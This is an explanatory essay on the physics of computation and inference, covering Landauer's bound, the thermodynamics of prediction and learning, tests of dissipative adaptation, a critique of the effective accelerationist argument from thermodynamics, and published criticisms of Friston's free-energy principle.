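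*Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues, 2023) calls Landauer's bound "almost useless" for analysing real computers. Ribosomes, the parts of cells that assemble proteins from genetic instructions, come far closer to the bound than real computers do, within a factor of ten. *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit* (Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith, 2024) claims that today's semiconductors also approach it, but the figures for the H100 contradict this, at least for a whole chip.

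### Extra costs in real computers

No real computer could reach Landauer's bound, because real computers have to finish on time, handle varied data and work with separate parts. Wolpert and colleagues calculate the additional entropy production due to these constraints using stochastic thermodynamics, the branch of physics that includes Crooks's relation.

Speed is one source of extra cost. In units of k, entropy production σ obeys

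σ ≥ (total change in probabilities)² / 2A,

where A is the average number of random jumps between states during the process. Erasing a fair bit changes the probability of 0 from 1/2 to 1 and the probability of 1 from 1/2 to 0, a total change of 1. If the bit jumps 100 times on average during the erasure, σ is at least 0.005. If it has time for only one jump, σ is at least 0.5.

A device also wastes energy when it handles data it does not suit. Suppose an eraser wastes no energy on bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, but someone uses it on bits that are 1 nine times in ten. It then wastes 0.37 kT per bit, because the true odds diverge by 0.37 nats from the odds that suit the device. Wolpert and colleagues call this the mismatch cost. Chips can't avoid it entirely, because their clock makes them repeat the same physical process at every tick while the statistics of their data change.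 *Thermodynamics of computations with absolute irreversibility, unidirectional transitions, and stochastic computation times* (2023) extends the calculation to programs whose running time is random.

Parts that work separately can also waste energy when their states are correlated. If two bits always match, together they hold only one bit of uncertainty, so a device that erased them jointly could release as little as kT ln 2 of heat, half of what two separate erasers would release.

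Condon and colleagues apply these ideas to whole circuits. A circuit can check whether n random bits are all 1 by combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. The entropy this circuit produces grows at least in proportion to n. A chain that takes in one bit at a time produces no more than a fixed amount of entropy, however large n is, but needs many more sequential steps.

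In the examples with one or two bits, the extra energy required is less than one kT, so such minimums explain little of the gap in today's chips. Chips use much of their energy to move data between components and to stop thermal noise from flipping bits. Wolpert and colleagues expect that minimum entropy production could become the main limit as technology improves.

### The cost of useless memory

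Memory can waste energy even before it is erased. *The thermodynamics of prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) describes a system, such as a molecule in a fluctuating cell, that responds to a changing signal. The signal first changes while the system's state stays the same, and this does work on the system. The system then relaxes towards equilibrium with the new signal.

The system's memory is the mutual information between its state and the current signal, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Its predictive information is the mutual information between the same state and the next signal. In nats, the average work dissipated when the signal changes is

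W = kT × (memory − predictive information).

This follows from the formula for thermodynamic free energy, U − TS, where S is the uncertainty about the system's state given the signal. When the signal changes, the work done equals the change in U. But the state usually matches the new signal less closely than the old one, so S rises. Free energy therefore increases by less than the work done, and the difference is lost.

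Suppose the signal is a dial with eight equally likely positions, and the system's state copies the current position, so the system remembers 3 bits. At each step, the dial either stays where it is or moves one place clockwise, with equal probability. The state therefore narrows the next position down to two of the eight, which makes 2 of the 3 bits predictive. Because of the remaining bit, the system dissipates kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, at each step. This dissipation would be zero if the next position were completely predictable, and would triple if it were completely random, because none of the 3 bits would then help predict it.

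Still and colleagues conclude that any system that keeps a memory and uses energy as efficiently as possible must be predictive. But a system with no memory also wastes no energy in this step, so the equation doesn't explain why a system would start remembering. They suggest that organisms may have adapted to predict because saving energy helps them compete and reproduce, in which case the direction comes from natural selection.

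*On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020) argues instead that the second law and the universe's low-entropy beginning are enough to drive systems towards efficient prediction. The argument relies on relations like those behind England's dissipative adaptation, so it has the same weakness, that other factors can outweigh dissipation.

The link between prediction and saving energy also has limits. Quenneville and Sivak (2018), in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems*, find that useless memory accounts for all the dissipation when the signal changes very slowly, but that relaxation also wastes energy when the signal changes faster. In *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing* (2013), a model receptor senses the present signal best when it responds very fast, which dissipates nothing. It predicts three-eighths of a cycle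 ahead best when it responds at about the signal's frequency, where it dissipates the most. Better prediction can therefore use more energy, which is compatible with the equation because the equation concerns only the next step.

The derivation also assumes that the system does not affect the signal. This excludes any agent whose actions change what it senses next.

### The cost of learning

*Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning* (Goldt and Seifert, 2016) derives a similar limit for a model neuron that learns whether to fire for each pattern in a set. The correct answers are random, so the neuron can only memorise them. Thermal noise randomly shifts the weights of its connections, a spring-like force pulls them towards zero, and a learning force pushes them towards values that give the correct answers.

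The information learnt about an answer is the mutual information between the correct answer and the neuron's answer. Goldt and Seifert prove that the total information learnt over all patterns can't exceed the entropy production of the weights, in units of k. Learning an answer fully means gaining ln 2 nats, which dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. They define efficiency as the information learnt divided by the entropy produced, so it can't exceed 1.

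In the simplest case, the neuron has one weight and learns one pattern. The learning force rises steadily to a strength ν over a time τ, measured in units of the time the weight takes to settle. The heat released, in units of kT, is

Q = ν²(e^(−τ) + τ − 1) / τ².

If ν is 3, the neuron ends up giving the right answer about 93 per cent of the time, so it has learnt 0.44 of the 0.69 nats available. Applying the force suddenly releases 4.5 kT of heat, while building it up over 100 units of time releases only 0.09 kT. The weight's entropy also rises by about 0.69 k in both cases. The efficiency is therefore less than 9 per cent for sudden learning and about 57 per cent for slow learning.

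Goldt and Seifert study Hebbian learning with many weights and patterns. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between neurons that should fire together. In this case, its efficiency never reaches 1, even if learning is infinitely slow.

Q does not depend on whether the neuron learns something true. If someone swaps the correct answer for the wrong one, the learning force changes sign but Q stays the same. The neuron learns the wrong answer just as efficiently, and whoever supplies the answers determines what it learns.

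The proof covers only learning without feedback, where the neuron's own answers don't affect the corrections to its weights. Language models learn by correcting errors in their own predictions, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

### Does better inference save energy?

An active inference agent lowers variational free energy, F, but also needs thermodynamic free energy to run. Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston (2013), in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, argue that reducing one should reduce the other. They divide F into complexity and inaccuracy. They reason that without sensory input, a brain would settle at thermodynamic equilibrium, where its thermodynamic free energy is lowest, and its beliefs would return to the prior, where complexity is zero. Because complexity and thermodynamic free energy are both lowest in this state, Sengupta and colleagues associate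 lower complexity with lower metabolic energy use.

It is hard to accept that a living brain is at equilibrium. Sengupta and colleagues explain in the same paper that neurons spend energy pumping ions even when they send no signals. They allow that the brain might instead reach a nonequilibrium steady state, but thermodynamic free energy need not be lowest there.

Even if complexity does track metabolic energy use, lowering F can raise both. In the smoke example, someone who smells smoke but keeps their prior belief, a 10 per cent chance of fire, has zero complexity and an F of 1.459 nats. Moving to the correct belief lowers F to 1.309 nats but raises complexity to 0.201 nats. Someone who starts out certain of a fire lowers both F and complexity by moving to the correct belief. Whether better inference would save energy therefore depends on the agent's starting belief.

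Fields and colleagues treat the energy supply explicitly. They argue that models of active inference usually count food as just another preferred observation, which hides the competition between gathering information and gathering fuel. For the simplest kind of agent, they write the energy needed as

energy = f(n) × β × kT.

Here n is the number of bits the agent exchanges with its surroundings, and f(n) is the number it changes irreversibly, which is at least n. The factor β measures inefficiency and is at least ln 2. An agent that exchanges 1,000 bits therefore needs at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules. If it changes 50 bits for every bit it exchanges and its components are ten times less efficient, it needs 500 times as much energy.

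Sensing finer detail requires more bits, which raises the minimum energy required. Fields and colleagues use this to explain why an animal that distinguishes many objects needs a large brain and plenty of food, while a plant in a stable climate can manage with less. They also accept that accurate predictions can save energy, since an agent has less to update when it observes what it expected.

But F does not appear in their formula, so an agent's energy use can't be calculated just from how far it has lowered F. Two computers can run the same active inference program and reach the same F while one uses ten times as much electricity as the other. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) notes that active inference implies a link with energy use but does not express it as a ratio of information gained to energy used. An agent that lowers F can therefore use more or less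 thermodynamic free energy, depending on the task and the hardware.

### How far the bounds constrain AI

These bounds currently place almost no limit on what AI systems can learn. Suppose a language model has a trillion weights of 16 bits each, and every bit holds something it has learnt. At kT ln 2 per bit, learning all of it would require at least about 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules. A single H100 at full power uses that much energy in less than a ten-billionth of a second.

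In practice, the limit is the electricity that hardware uses. Condon and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and its projection that this will roughly double by 2030. Developers therefore have good reason to make models smaller and remove useless memory. Nearly all the energy this saves comes from doing fewer operations and moving less data, and the saving that Still's equation describes is far too small to notice.

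This could change if hardware came much closer to the bounds. Chips that use 250,000 times the minimum energy today would take about 45 years to reach it if their efficiency doubled every two and a half years. Still and colleagues suggest that engineers could then use their result to choose the most energy-efficient way to make predictions in hardware. Engineers would still have to decide what the hardware should predict.

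## Do driven systems dissipate ever more, and would that favour advanced AI?

The minimum energy needed for learning doesn't depend on what a system learns, so it gives no reason to expect smarter machines. Some physicists and technologists look for a reason elsewhere in thermodynamics. They argue that matter with a flow of energy through it tends to dissipate more and more energy, and that intelligence speeds this up.

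### Simulated chemistry

In *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*, Horowitz and England (2017) simulated a mixture of 25 chemicals connected by random reactions with random rates. An outside source pushed some of the reactions in one direction. How strongly it pushed depended on the concentrations of the chemicals, and only rare combinations received a strong push, so the mixture could draw energy from its surroundings only with difficulty.

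Many of the simulated mixtures settled into equilibrium. But Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) reports that mixtures reached states of extreme forcing, in the 99th percentile of all possible outcomes, four times as often as expected. Chemistry World's *Does adaptation lead to a molecular Darwinism?* explains that a mixture that happens upon a rare combination receives enough energy to stay there, while others relax towards equilibrium. The simulation has no cycles of replication and selection, so Darwinian evolution can't be the cause.

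This is good evidence that driven matter can become tuned to an energy source without evolving, but weaker evidence for a general law, because a small probability may still be small after it quadruples. The physicist Michael Lässig told Quanta Magazine that it was perhaps too early to say whether a result from such a small system would generalise. Eugene Shakhnovich, a Harvard chemist who supervised England's undergraduate research, called any claims about biology or the origin of life "pure and shameless speculations".

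England also worked with Tal Kachman and Jeremy Owen to simulate particles that form and break bonds under a vibrating force. Over time the particles absorbed more energy because their structure came to resonate with the vibration.

Ecological models can give a similar result. *Closed ecosystems extract energy through self-organized nutrient cycles* (Goyal et al., 2023) models communities in which each species takes as much energy as it can from its environment. Diverse communities extracted close to the maximum possible energy, about 100 times as much as random collections of species. Survival may select for high extraction, since a community that extracts too little energy can't sustain itself.

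### Robots in a ring

In 2021 Chvykov, England and colleagues tested their low-rattling rule on small robots with two flapping arms each. A robot could not travel by itself, but robots pushed one another around when they touched. The researchers put three of them inside a ring and programmed their arms to repeat a fixed pattern.

The robots kept returning to a few orderly "dances", in which they pushed one another gently and regularly. When the researchers made the arm movements random, the order disappeared. The robots spent most of their time in the arrangements that were calm according to the rule.

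This supports the rule in a real system, although a very small one built for the purpose. It doesn't support a general rise in dissipation, because a calm arrangement can use a lot of energy or a little.

### Silver particles in a circuit

The most direct test of whether dissipation rises is in a preprint by Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026), *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*. They suspended silver flakes or nanowires in alcohol between two electrodes 6 millimetres apart and applied a voltage through a resistor that limited the current. The electric field pulled the particles into a chain. Once the chain joined the electrodes, the sample's resistance fell sharply, in about half a millisecond in one run.

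In this circuit, the researchers could calculate the maximum dissipation in advance. It is V²/R, where V is the supply voltage and R is the resistor's resistance, which gives 12.8 milliwatts at 80 volts and 500,000 ohms. This matters because, as Han and colleagues point out, one can otherwise call whatever a system does the maximum that its constraints allow.

Han and colleagues report 21 runs in which a single sample of flakes formed a chain, with the final current averaging 96.6 per cent of the maximum. In another 15 runs, two samples shared one supply, and the average was 97.6 per cent. Only one sample ended up with a working chain in 14 of these runs, because the first chain lowered the voltage across both samples and left too little for a second to form. They take these results as support for a law of maximum entropy production, by which a system follows the path that dissipates the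 available energy fastest.

The experiment shows a real form of competition without life, but Ohm's law explains why the final current was so high. If the chain has resistance r, the current is V/(R + r). To reach 96.6 per cent of the maximum current, r only has to fall to about 3.5 per cent of R, or 17,600 ohms with the larger resistor. A copper wire between the electrodes would bring the current even closer to the maximum.

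Whether dissipation rises also depends on what counts as the system. The heat released inside the sample peaks when r equals R, then falls as the chain conducts better, even though the whole circuit's dissipation keeps rising. When the current reaches 96.6 per cent of the maximum, the sample releases only about 3 per cent of the total heat, and the resistor releases the rest.

Whether a chain raises or lowers dissipation also depends on the power supply. Han and colleagues held the voltage constant, so lower resistance meant more heat. If the current were held constant instead, the heat would equal the current squared times the resistance, so the same chain would reduce it. Repeating the experiment this way would be a good test of the proposed law, because any chains that still formed would lower the circuit's dissipation.

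Two working chains would also conduct slightly better than one. Han and colleagues accept that a rule selecting the final state with the most dissipation would predict two chains. They prefer a rule about which path grows fastest at each moment. That rule fits the outcome but does not guarantee that the system ends at the highest possible dissipation.

### Evidence against a general direction

Baiesi and Maes (2017) argue in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* that living things do not generally work better when they produce more entropy. In models of molecular motors, daily biological clocks and the way senses adapt to a constant stimulus, producing more entropy sometimes brings no improvement or makes performance worse. They attribute this to the fact that performance also depends on features of the kinetics that have no preferred direction in time, such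 as how often a molecule switches between two shapes, whereas entropy production measures only the imbalance between forward and reverse changes.

Microbes also seem to have an optimal level of dissipation, according to *Optimal energy dissipation in growing microorganisms and rectification columns* (2014). The amount of new biomass a microbe makes from its food peaks at an intermediate level, and measurements put growing microbes near this peak. A microbe that dissipates too little grows inefficiently because maintaining itself takes up more of its resources.

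*Why life is hot* (2025), a preprint, attributes much of the heat that organisms produce to a mechanism for optimising fitness. The fitness benefit levels off as heat production rises, and organisms seem to operate near that point. The paper also notes that heat production per gram stays within a narrow band across organisms whose masses span 20 orders of magnitude. This is hard to reconcile with a steady push towards more dissipation per gram of living matter, although total dissipation could still rise as life spreads.

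Some researchers propose instead that systems tend towards efficiency. *A Drive towards Thermodynamic Efficiency for Dissipative Structures in Chemical Reaction Networks* argues for this tendency using simulated chemistry. *Application of Finite-Time and Control Thermodynamics to Biological Processes at Multiple Scales* proposes that natural selection minimises waste heat, meaning heat that brings no gain in speed or any other benefit. An organism could then produce a lot of heat while wasting very little of it.

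Dewar's proof of maximum entropy production doesn't settle the question either. Geoffrey Grinstein and Ralph Linsker found in 2007 that an error in the proof invalidates the result far from equilibrium, the regime that matters for life and computers.

England's position is more cautious than many summaries of it. He used the shattering wine glass to illustrate that dissipation need not keep rising. Discussing the simulated chemistry with Quanta Magazine, he said a mixture isn't guaranteed to acquire the special structure. He also said he wasn't claiming to know where life came from.

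### The effective accelerationist argument

Effective accelerationists, who often shorten the name to e/acc, want to speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, under the pen name Beff Jezos, helped found the movement. Its thermodynamic case appears in a 2022 post on his blog, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. The argument has roughly seven steps:

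1. Life emerged through dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
3. Evolution is a special case of this, because more copies of an organism consume free energy faster.
4. Intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation, which helps living things to find resources.
5. Companies, states and markets adapt in the same way, so capitalism is a form of intelligence.
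6. There is therefore a thermodynamic bias towards greater and smarter civilisations, whether or not their intelligence is biological.
7. People should follow this "will of the universe" and help to accelerate it.

Step 1 treats England's hypothesis as a fact. Step 2 keeps only one of the four terms in his equation, the dissipated work. One of the dropped terms, the chance of reversal, can cancel the effect of dissipation. Nobody can calculate the chance that a civilisation returns to its starting state, so nobody knows which term is larger.

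The equation also applies only to a system with an outside source of work and surroundings at a fixed temperature. It might apply to a pond, but not to the universe, which has nothing outside it. If the universe did favour whatever produced the most entropy, it would favour black holes over civilisations. A civilisation that turned a whole kilogram of matter into heat at 300 kelvin would produce about 3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kelvin of entropy. Dropping that kilogram into a black hole three times as heavy as the Sun would produce about 4 × 10²⁴, more than ten billion times as much.

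Step 3 gets natural selection backwards. Organisms that copy themselves spread because their descendants inherit the ability to copy themselves, however much heat copying releases. When food is scarce, a strain can outcompete others by wasting less food and making more copies from each gram.

In its argument about markets, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* relies on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Fitness here means reproductive success, and the nearest equivalent for a company is growth. A company can grow by curing a disease or by dumping its waste in a river, so the theorem doesn't show that competition raises what the post calls "utility".

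### A planet with and without life

Steps 4 and 6 hold only if intelligence raises dissipation substantially. On a planet lit by a star, intelligence may hardly affect it. The Earth sends nearly all the solar energy it absorbs back to space as infrared radiation, and a bare, rocky planet would do the same. Mercury, which has no life, absorbs roughly as much sunlight in total as the Earth.

Life can increase or decrease the amount of sunlight the Earth absorbs by changing how much light the ground reflects or how many clouds form. About 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth, and roughly 30 per cent of it is reflected. If the Earth reflected 29 per cent instead, it would absorb about 1,700 terawatts more, which is over 80 times humanity's current energy use. Anyone who wanted to maximise dissipation could therefore achieve more by darkening the Earth's surface than by building data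 centres.

A data centre that runs on solar power adds even less dissipation than its electricity use suggests, because the ground beneath the panels would have turned much of the same sunlight into heat. Coal and uranium, by contrast, can stay in the ground for hundreds of millions of years, and people release their energy much sooner. Intelligence therefore does affect dissipation, but so far the effect is small on the scale of the planet.

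Greater dissipation also doesn't require greater intelligence. A forest fire releases a lot of heat and has no intelligence. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that we needn't fear highly intelligent AI without consciousness, because conscious systems would have a thermodynamic advantage. But England's equation has no term for consciousness or intelligence, so two machines with the same values for all four of its terms are equally likely outcomes, even if only one is conscious.

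### Rates of change

Even if thermodynamics favoured a future with advanced AI, that would not determine when it arrived. The speed of a change depends on the barriers along the way, as in Landauer's example of the heated slope. Wood and air would release energy by turning into ash and carbon dioxide, but a wooden house can stand for centuries if nothing ignites it.

The silver particles show how large this effect can be. Han and colleagues found that the time a chain of nanowires took to form was roughly inversely proportional to the voltage to the power of 6.5, so halving the voltage would make the wait about 90 times longer. Even at the same voltage, the times varied by up to a factor of 100. At lower voltages, flakes formed no chains at all because they sank to the bottom first. Knowing only that a chain would raise dissipation would not have let anyone predict how long it would take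 to form, or whether it would form at all.

For AI, the barriers include the supply of chips and electricity, the cost of training and the decisions of governments. A forecast needs measurements of these barriers. A government can delay a data centre by ten years without violating any law of thermodynamics, just as a fire brigade can keep a forest from burning.

### From "favoured" to "good"

Step 7 infers what people should want from what tends to happen. A comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* compares this to a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the nutrients in her body could feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that doesn't give the patient a reason to accept dying.

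It is also unclear why anyone needs to act on the argument. If the bias is strong enough to overcome human resistance, accelerationists needn't help it. If their help makes a difference, then so can other people's efforts to slow AI down, and thermodynamics doesn't determine who wins. An accelerationist could answer that the outcome is certain but better reached sooner. They would then need a separate reason to value it, such as the diseases AI might cure.

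### The best reply

Defenders have a stronger case if they argue from competition instead of a universal law. In 1922 Alfred Lotka proposed that natural selection favours organisms that capture and use more of the available energy. Han and colleagues add that a structure can suppress its rivals by using up the energy they need. If this applies to AI, countries or companies with more electricity and computing power could outgrow the rest and leave them with less.

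This reply is plausible, and it doesn't require the universe to favour anything. But it works only if using more energy gives an advantage and there is more energy to capture. A company that gets the same results from a smaller model can also win. The reply therefore supports a forecast about particular industries at particular times, which economists could check against data on energy use, costs and market share.

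*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also makes a case against regulation that doesn't depend on physics. It argues that officials rely on models too simple for a complex economy, and that competition is better at finding new uses for a technology. Evidence about past regulation could support or weaken this case.

Han and colleagues make predictions that go far beyond their experiments. On the Kardashev scale, a Type I civilisation uses as much power as its planet receives from its star, and a Type II civilisation uses the star's whole output. They claim that humanity, if it survives its present phase, "will inevitably" reach Type I within 200 to 500 years, and Type II within 3,000 to 10,000 years after that. They call this a thermodynamic trajectory that is not optional.

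Han and colleagues' own graph gives different dates. It extends past growth in energy use of about 1.5 per cent a year and reaches Type I around 2600, more than 500 years away, and Type II around 4100, only 1,500 years later. The dates also depend heavily on the growth rate, which the proposed law doesn't specify. Starting from today's 20 terawatts, humanity would take about 290 years at 3 per cent annual growth to match the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and about 870 years at 1 per cent. Han and colleagues do describe their dates as probable rather than definite, which is hard to reconcile with "inevitably".

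### Intelligence as work per nat

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, a preprint by Fagan (2026), develops the link between intelligence and the degrading of gradients in more detail. Fagan defines an agent's causal footprint as the difference in total dissipation between two histories of the world that start the same, one in which the agent acts on its surroundings and one in which it stays passive. The footprint therefore excludes the dissipation from a fire that would have burned anyway.

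Fagan then counts only the part of the footprint that serves a chosen goal. He defines intelligence as this goal-directed work divided by the information that the agent irreversibly processes, in nats. Suppose someone flips a switch, and a 1-kilowatt heater warms a room for an hour. The flip takes one bit, or 0.69 nats, and the work is 3.6 million joules. If warming the room is the goal and the switch is the whole agent, its intelligence by this definition is about 5 million joules per nat.

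By this measure, a switch could easily score higher than a mathematician, who processes far more information but may change very little outside her office. Fagan can avoid some odd results by how he chooses the goal and the agent's boundary. He proposes drawing the boundary where it gives the highest efficiency, but someone still has to choose the goal, and two researchers who choose different goals could give the same machine very different scores.

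Intelligent action can also preserve gradients. A firefighter who saves a forest causes less dissipation than if she had done nothing, so her causal footprint is negative whatever her goal. Fagan's definition counts an agent as more intelligent if it does the same work while irreversibly processing less information, so it gives no reason to expect more intelligent machines to dissipate more heat.

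A measurement could refute one part of the theory. Fagan extends Landauer's bound from heat to other conserved quantities, such as angular momentum, and derives the minimum amount of each that irreversible computation must expend. If a device repeatedly erased random bits while expending less than this minimum, the bound would be wrong. But confirming the bound would not show that work per nat measures intelligence, because the bound applies to any device that erases information.

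Researchers could test the definition by fixing the goals and boundaries in advance, calculating the score for a range of AI systems and comparing it with how well those systems solve unfamiliar problems. If the two rankings differed widely, the score would be measuring something other than intelligence. A simpler experiment could test the broader claim that greater intelligence degrades gradients faster. Researchers could have AI controllers of increasing ability heat the same building to the same temperature and measure how much fuel each one burns. If the most capable controller burned the least, that would be a counterexample to the claim.

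## Does the free-energy principle rule anything out?

An experiment could show that driven matter doesn't always dissipate more energy. Friston and his co-authors present the free-energy principle as mathematics that holds for anything that persists with a boundary, so it is harder to say what experiment could count against it. Some critics have found errors in the mathematics. Others accept the mathematics but doubt that it has consequences for organisms or brains.

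### Errors in the 2013 argument

In 2013 Friston argued that the internal states of anything with a Markov blanket will appear to have solved a Bayesian inference problem. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai divide this argument into six steps and find that three fail.

One error concerns the definition of the blanket. In 2013 Friston defined it by which states directly influence which, whereas later papers define it by statistical independence. Biehl and colleagues show that neither definition implies the other. One of their counterexamples has four variables: one external, one sensory, one active and one internal. The external and internal variables don't directly influence each other, but their formula gives a correlation of about 0.15 between the two even when we know the values of the blanket variables.

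This can happen because the present state of a blanket doesn't record its past. Two people who heard the same radio programme this morning know some of the same things, even if they have never met. Their knowledge is still correlated after we account for what the radio is playing now.

Friston also claimed that the system's motion can be written as a descent on variational free energy, F, and that the beliefs encoded by its internal states must therefore be correct. Biehl and colleagues show that the motion can't always be written this way. Even when it can, the beliefs may be arbitrarily wrong, because an error that raises F by the same amount everywhere doesn't change its slope. Suppose the temperature outside has a variance of 1/2 given the state of the blanket, and the belief is always centred 10 degrees too high. The divergence of the belief from the true distribution is then 100 nats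 for every state of the blanket, so F has the same slope as it would for a perfect belief.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They accept some of the criticisms but think none undermines the principle. They limit it to systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket, and concede that early versions did not make this explicit. They also argue that the size of the error in the beliefs doesn't matter if it is the same for every average internal state, but accept that nothing guarantees this.

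The reply preserves the equations of motion but weakens their interpretation. If the same motion is compatible with both a perfect belief and one that is always 10 degrees off, the motion is no evidence that the system represents its surroundings accurately. Friston, Da Costa and Parr even deny that the principle includes the claim that systems minimise F. They write that settling into a steady state "can always be read as approximating approximate Bayesian inference". If so, no observation of a system at steady state could count against that reading.

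Newer versions assign the belief to the average internal state for each state of the blanket, instead of to the actual internal state. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a different theory and say that their technical critique doesn't apply to it. But they point out that anyone who knows the blanket's state can calculate this average. In Da Costa's three-variable example, the belief is centred on −b/2, which depends only on the blanket variable b, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the inside of the system rather than to its blanket.

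In his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), Da Costa writes that while studying with Friston he realised the principle was "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous foundations, and that he devoted his doctorate to supplying them. None of these errors affects artificial agents designed to minimise free energy.

### How few linear systems qualify

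In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Miguel Aguilera and colleagues test the newer argument on some of the simplest systems it could apply to. Each variable drifts back towards its average at a rate of 1, random noise disturbs it, and the other variables push it weakly. These systems are linear, so they could work out the consequences exactly.

Most of these systems have no exact Markov blanket, but many have an approximate one. Suppose the sensory and active variables each influence both the external and the internal variable with a strength of 0.1. Once we know the values of the sensory and active variables, the correlation between the internal and external variables is only about 0.005.

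The derivation also requires that there be no circulation between different kinds of state, which is a much harder condition to meet. When variables affect each other only weakly, the circulation between two of them is proportional to the difference between their effects on each other. Sensory states affect internal states, but internal states don't directly affect sensory states. The circulation between them can therefore be zero only if sensory states have no direct effect on internal states either, which would mean, for example, that the eye has no direct effect on the brain.

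This leaves a chain from external to sensory to active to internal states, with each link equally strong in both directions. Biehl and colleagues arrive at a similar chain by another route and question whether its middle variables should still be called "sensory" and "active". Aguilera and colleagues add that living things usually depend on asymmetry. A cell membrane, for instance, has different inner and outer surfaces and helps control what enters and leaves the cell.

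Friston, Da Costa and Parr propose a milder condition. They allow circulation between internal and active states, as in the brain rhythms that drive breathing, and between external and sensory states, as when sound vibrates an eardrum, but not between sensory and internal states. This exclusion makes any direct effect of the eye on the brain much weaker than the other links in a weakly coupled system. Aguilera and colleagues also say it is unclear how the milder condition leads a system to minimise free energy.

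### Average motion and actual motion

Aguilera and colleagues have another objection, which applies even to systems that meet every condition. The argument describes how states move on average when the blanket is in a given state, and this average can be a poor guide to what the system does. They illustrate the problem with two variables that spiral towards a resting point. A version with simple numbers is

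dy/dt = −y + 2b + noise

db/dt = −y − b + noise.

When b is 1, the average of y is 0.2 and the average rate at which y changes is −0.2 + 2, or 1.8. For any b, this rate is nine times the average of y. This relation doesn't describe how y moves over time, because b changes too. If it did, y would grow faster and faster. If the system starts at y = 0.2 and b = 1, and we ignore the noise, y instead rises to about 0.66, then falls, and is close to zero after two units of time.

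This example has circulation between y and b, which a defender could say the principle excludes. If we remove the circulation by making the two variables push each other equally, the average rate of change of y is exactly zero for every b, even though the average of y still moves whenever b does. The average rate therefore doesn't help to predict where y goes. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that organisms maximise their fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what one animal with its own history will do.

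Defenders of the principle have conceded part of this criticism. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that the equations were ambiguous about which motion they described, but argue that the critics misinterpret the slopes and minima of surprisal and free energy. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) calls the critics' derivations largely correct and agrees that a principle about states does not suit certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version about whole paths would restore the principle's explanatory power.

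Using paths solves the problem of the radio. If two listeners had nothing in common beforehand and we know everything the radio has broadcast, we can learn nothing more about one from what the other knows. The same holds for the inside and outside of a system that interact only through a blanket, with or without circulation, provided that their noise and starting points are independent. But the principle then covers more systems and rules out even fewer. A researcher also needs the equations of motion to calculate the most likely path, and those equations already predict it.

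### Is a Markov blanket a boundary?

In Judea Pearl's networks of causes, the Markov blanket of a variable consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Suppose fire and burnt toast can both cause smoke, and smoke sets off an alarm. The fire's blanket is then the smoke and the burnt toast. The toast is included because, when we know there is smoke, learning that someone burnt toast makes a fire less likely.

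The fire's Markov blanket includes the toast, even though the toast isn't part of the fire's physical surface. If someone leaves toast out of the model, the blanket shrinks to the smoke alone, without any change in the building.

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that researchers use the term "Markov blanket" for both a statistical tool, which belongs to a researcher's model, and a supposed physical boundary between an organism and the world. The paper calls the first a "Pearl blanket" and the second a "Friston blanket". The mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't show that Friston blankets exist, so that claim needs further assumptions. Da Costa's pair of systems with the same blanket but different direct influences supports this point.

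Critics also accuse Friston's school of the map-territory fallacy, which means mistaking a model for the thing it describes. A storm, for example, doesn't solve the equations that forecasters use to predict it. Ramstead and colleagues call this accusation the "map-territory fallacy fallacy". They reply that the internal states of the thing being modelled themselves carry information about its surroundings, so they are a second map, distinct from the scientist's. Similarly, a biologist can say that tree rings record past rainfall without mistaking her own description of the tree for the tree.

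This is a good answer to the charge of confusing a model with a thing, but a weaker answer to Bruineberg and colleagues. A tree's rings carry information about rainfall whether or not the tree infers anything, and they don't determine where the tree ends. Ramstead and colleagues start from a system already divided into internal, external and blanket states, so their argument can't show that this division is right.

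Ramstead and colleagues also argue that the principle is equivalent to Jaynes's method of maximising Shannon entropy. They conclude that the principle gives the best possible model of a thing, and that this blurs the distinction between map and territory, though they accept that people sometimes mistake their models for reality. But the method is only as good as the information someone gives it. If a person wrongly records the average roll of a fair die as 4.5, the method returns the best probabilities for a loaded die. Likewise, it can't correct a researcher who has drawn the thing's boundary in the wrong place.

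### From everything that exists to the brain

Daniel Williams (2022), in *Is the Brain an Organ for Free Energy Minimisation?*, argues that the principle seems informative about brains only because people switch between a descriptive claim, that we can redescribe anything that persists as minimising free energy, and an explanatory claim, that things persist because they minimise it. Williams thinks the descriptive claim is plausible but has no important implications for how the brain works. The explanatory claim would have such implications, but a system could persist for other reasons.

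Some descriptions of the principle make this switch easy. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* presents it as an explanation from first principles of why any physical thing looks as if it infers the properties of its environment. Even if this is right, explaining why a stone looks as if it performs inference doesn't explain how chemical bonds hold the stone together.

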